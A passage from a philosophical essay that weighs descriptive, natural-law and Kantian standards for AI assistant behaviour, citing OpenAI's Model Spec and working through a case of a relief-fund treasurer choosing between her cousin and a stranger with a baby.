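OpenAI's description puts more weight on experience and public comment. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains both background values and explicit rules. OpenAI revises the document as the company learns what users prefer and need, sees how the models behave in use, and hears from the public. In a February 2025 post, OpenAI said its models should be useful and safe, and should serve both "the needs of users and developers" and the company's mission of benefiting all of humanity.

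A natural lawyer would ask whether "needs" here means what people require in order to live well or only what they ask a product to do. Feedback is good evidence of what people want, but it is evidence of what they need only so far as they are good judges of that. The man asking about the odds at two in the morning may not be a good judge of what he needs.

### A cousin and a stranger

Marta is treasurer of her town's flood relief fund. Donors gave the money for whoever needed it most. The fund has £3,000 left, and she asks an AI assistant which of two applicants should get it. Luis, her cousin, has lost his kitchen. Ruth, a stranger, has no heating and a six-week-old baby.

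An assistant that relies on a descriptive model of what people do may well choose Luis, since Curry and colleagues found approval of helping family in most of the societies they studied, and many treasurers would quietly favour a cousin. If the data came mostly from well-run charities, it might choose Ruth. Either way, the answer depends on whose behaviour the developers happened to record, and the model gives the assistant no grounds for telling Marta that the usual behaviour is wrong. If the assistant had also learned how people justify themselves, it might even give her a respectable excuse.

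On a whole-nature standard, Marta's tie to Luis is part of her life and not just a bias to correct. The baby's need for warmth counts too, and reason has to put the two in order. Marta's affection is a good reason to spend Saturday helping Luis clear out his kitchen, but not to give him the £3,000, because the donors gave it for the neediest people in town. The assistant should recommend Ruth. It has no family of its own, so it can only consider the family tie as part of what is good for Marta and Luis. If its developers had modeled its character on human nature, it might have acquired something like family loyalty toward Marta, which would make it a worse adviser.

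A reason-only standard also favours Ruth. Marta's plan is to give the fund's money to a relative because she controls it and he has applied. If every treasurer did this, donors would stop trusting such funds and there would be no money to give. The plan therefore fails the generalization test, and the decision depends on the fund's terms. The assistant doesn't need a theory of family affection to reach this answer, but it does need to know that cold is more dangerous to a small baby than the loss of a kitchen is to a grown man.

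The two standards differ more if the £3,000 is Marta's own and both applicants have lost their kitchens. A plan to help relatives with one's own money passes the test because everyone could follow it, but so does a plan to help strangers. On the whole-nature standard, Marta has a reason to help Luis that doesn't apply to Ruth, and most people would probably agree. A Kantian can say that the duty to help others leaves her free to choose whom to help, but this makes her choice of Luis more a matter of taste than it seems to be.

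On either standard, the assistant could also point out that Marta shouldn't be deciding on her own cousin's application to the relief fund, and suggest that she ask another trustee.
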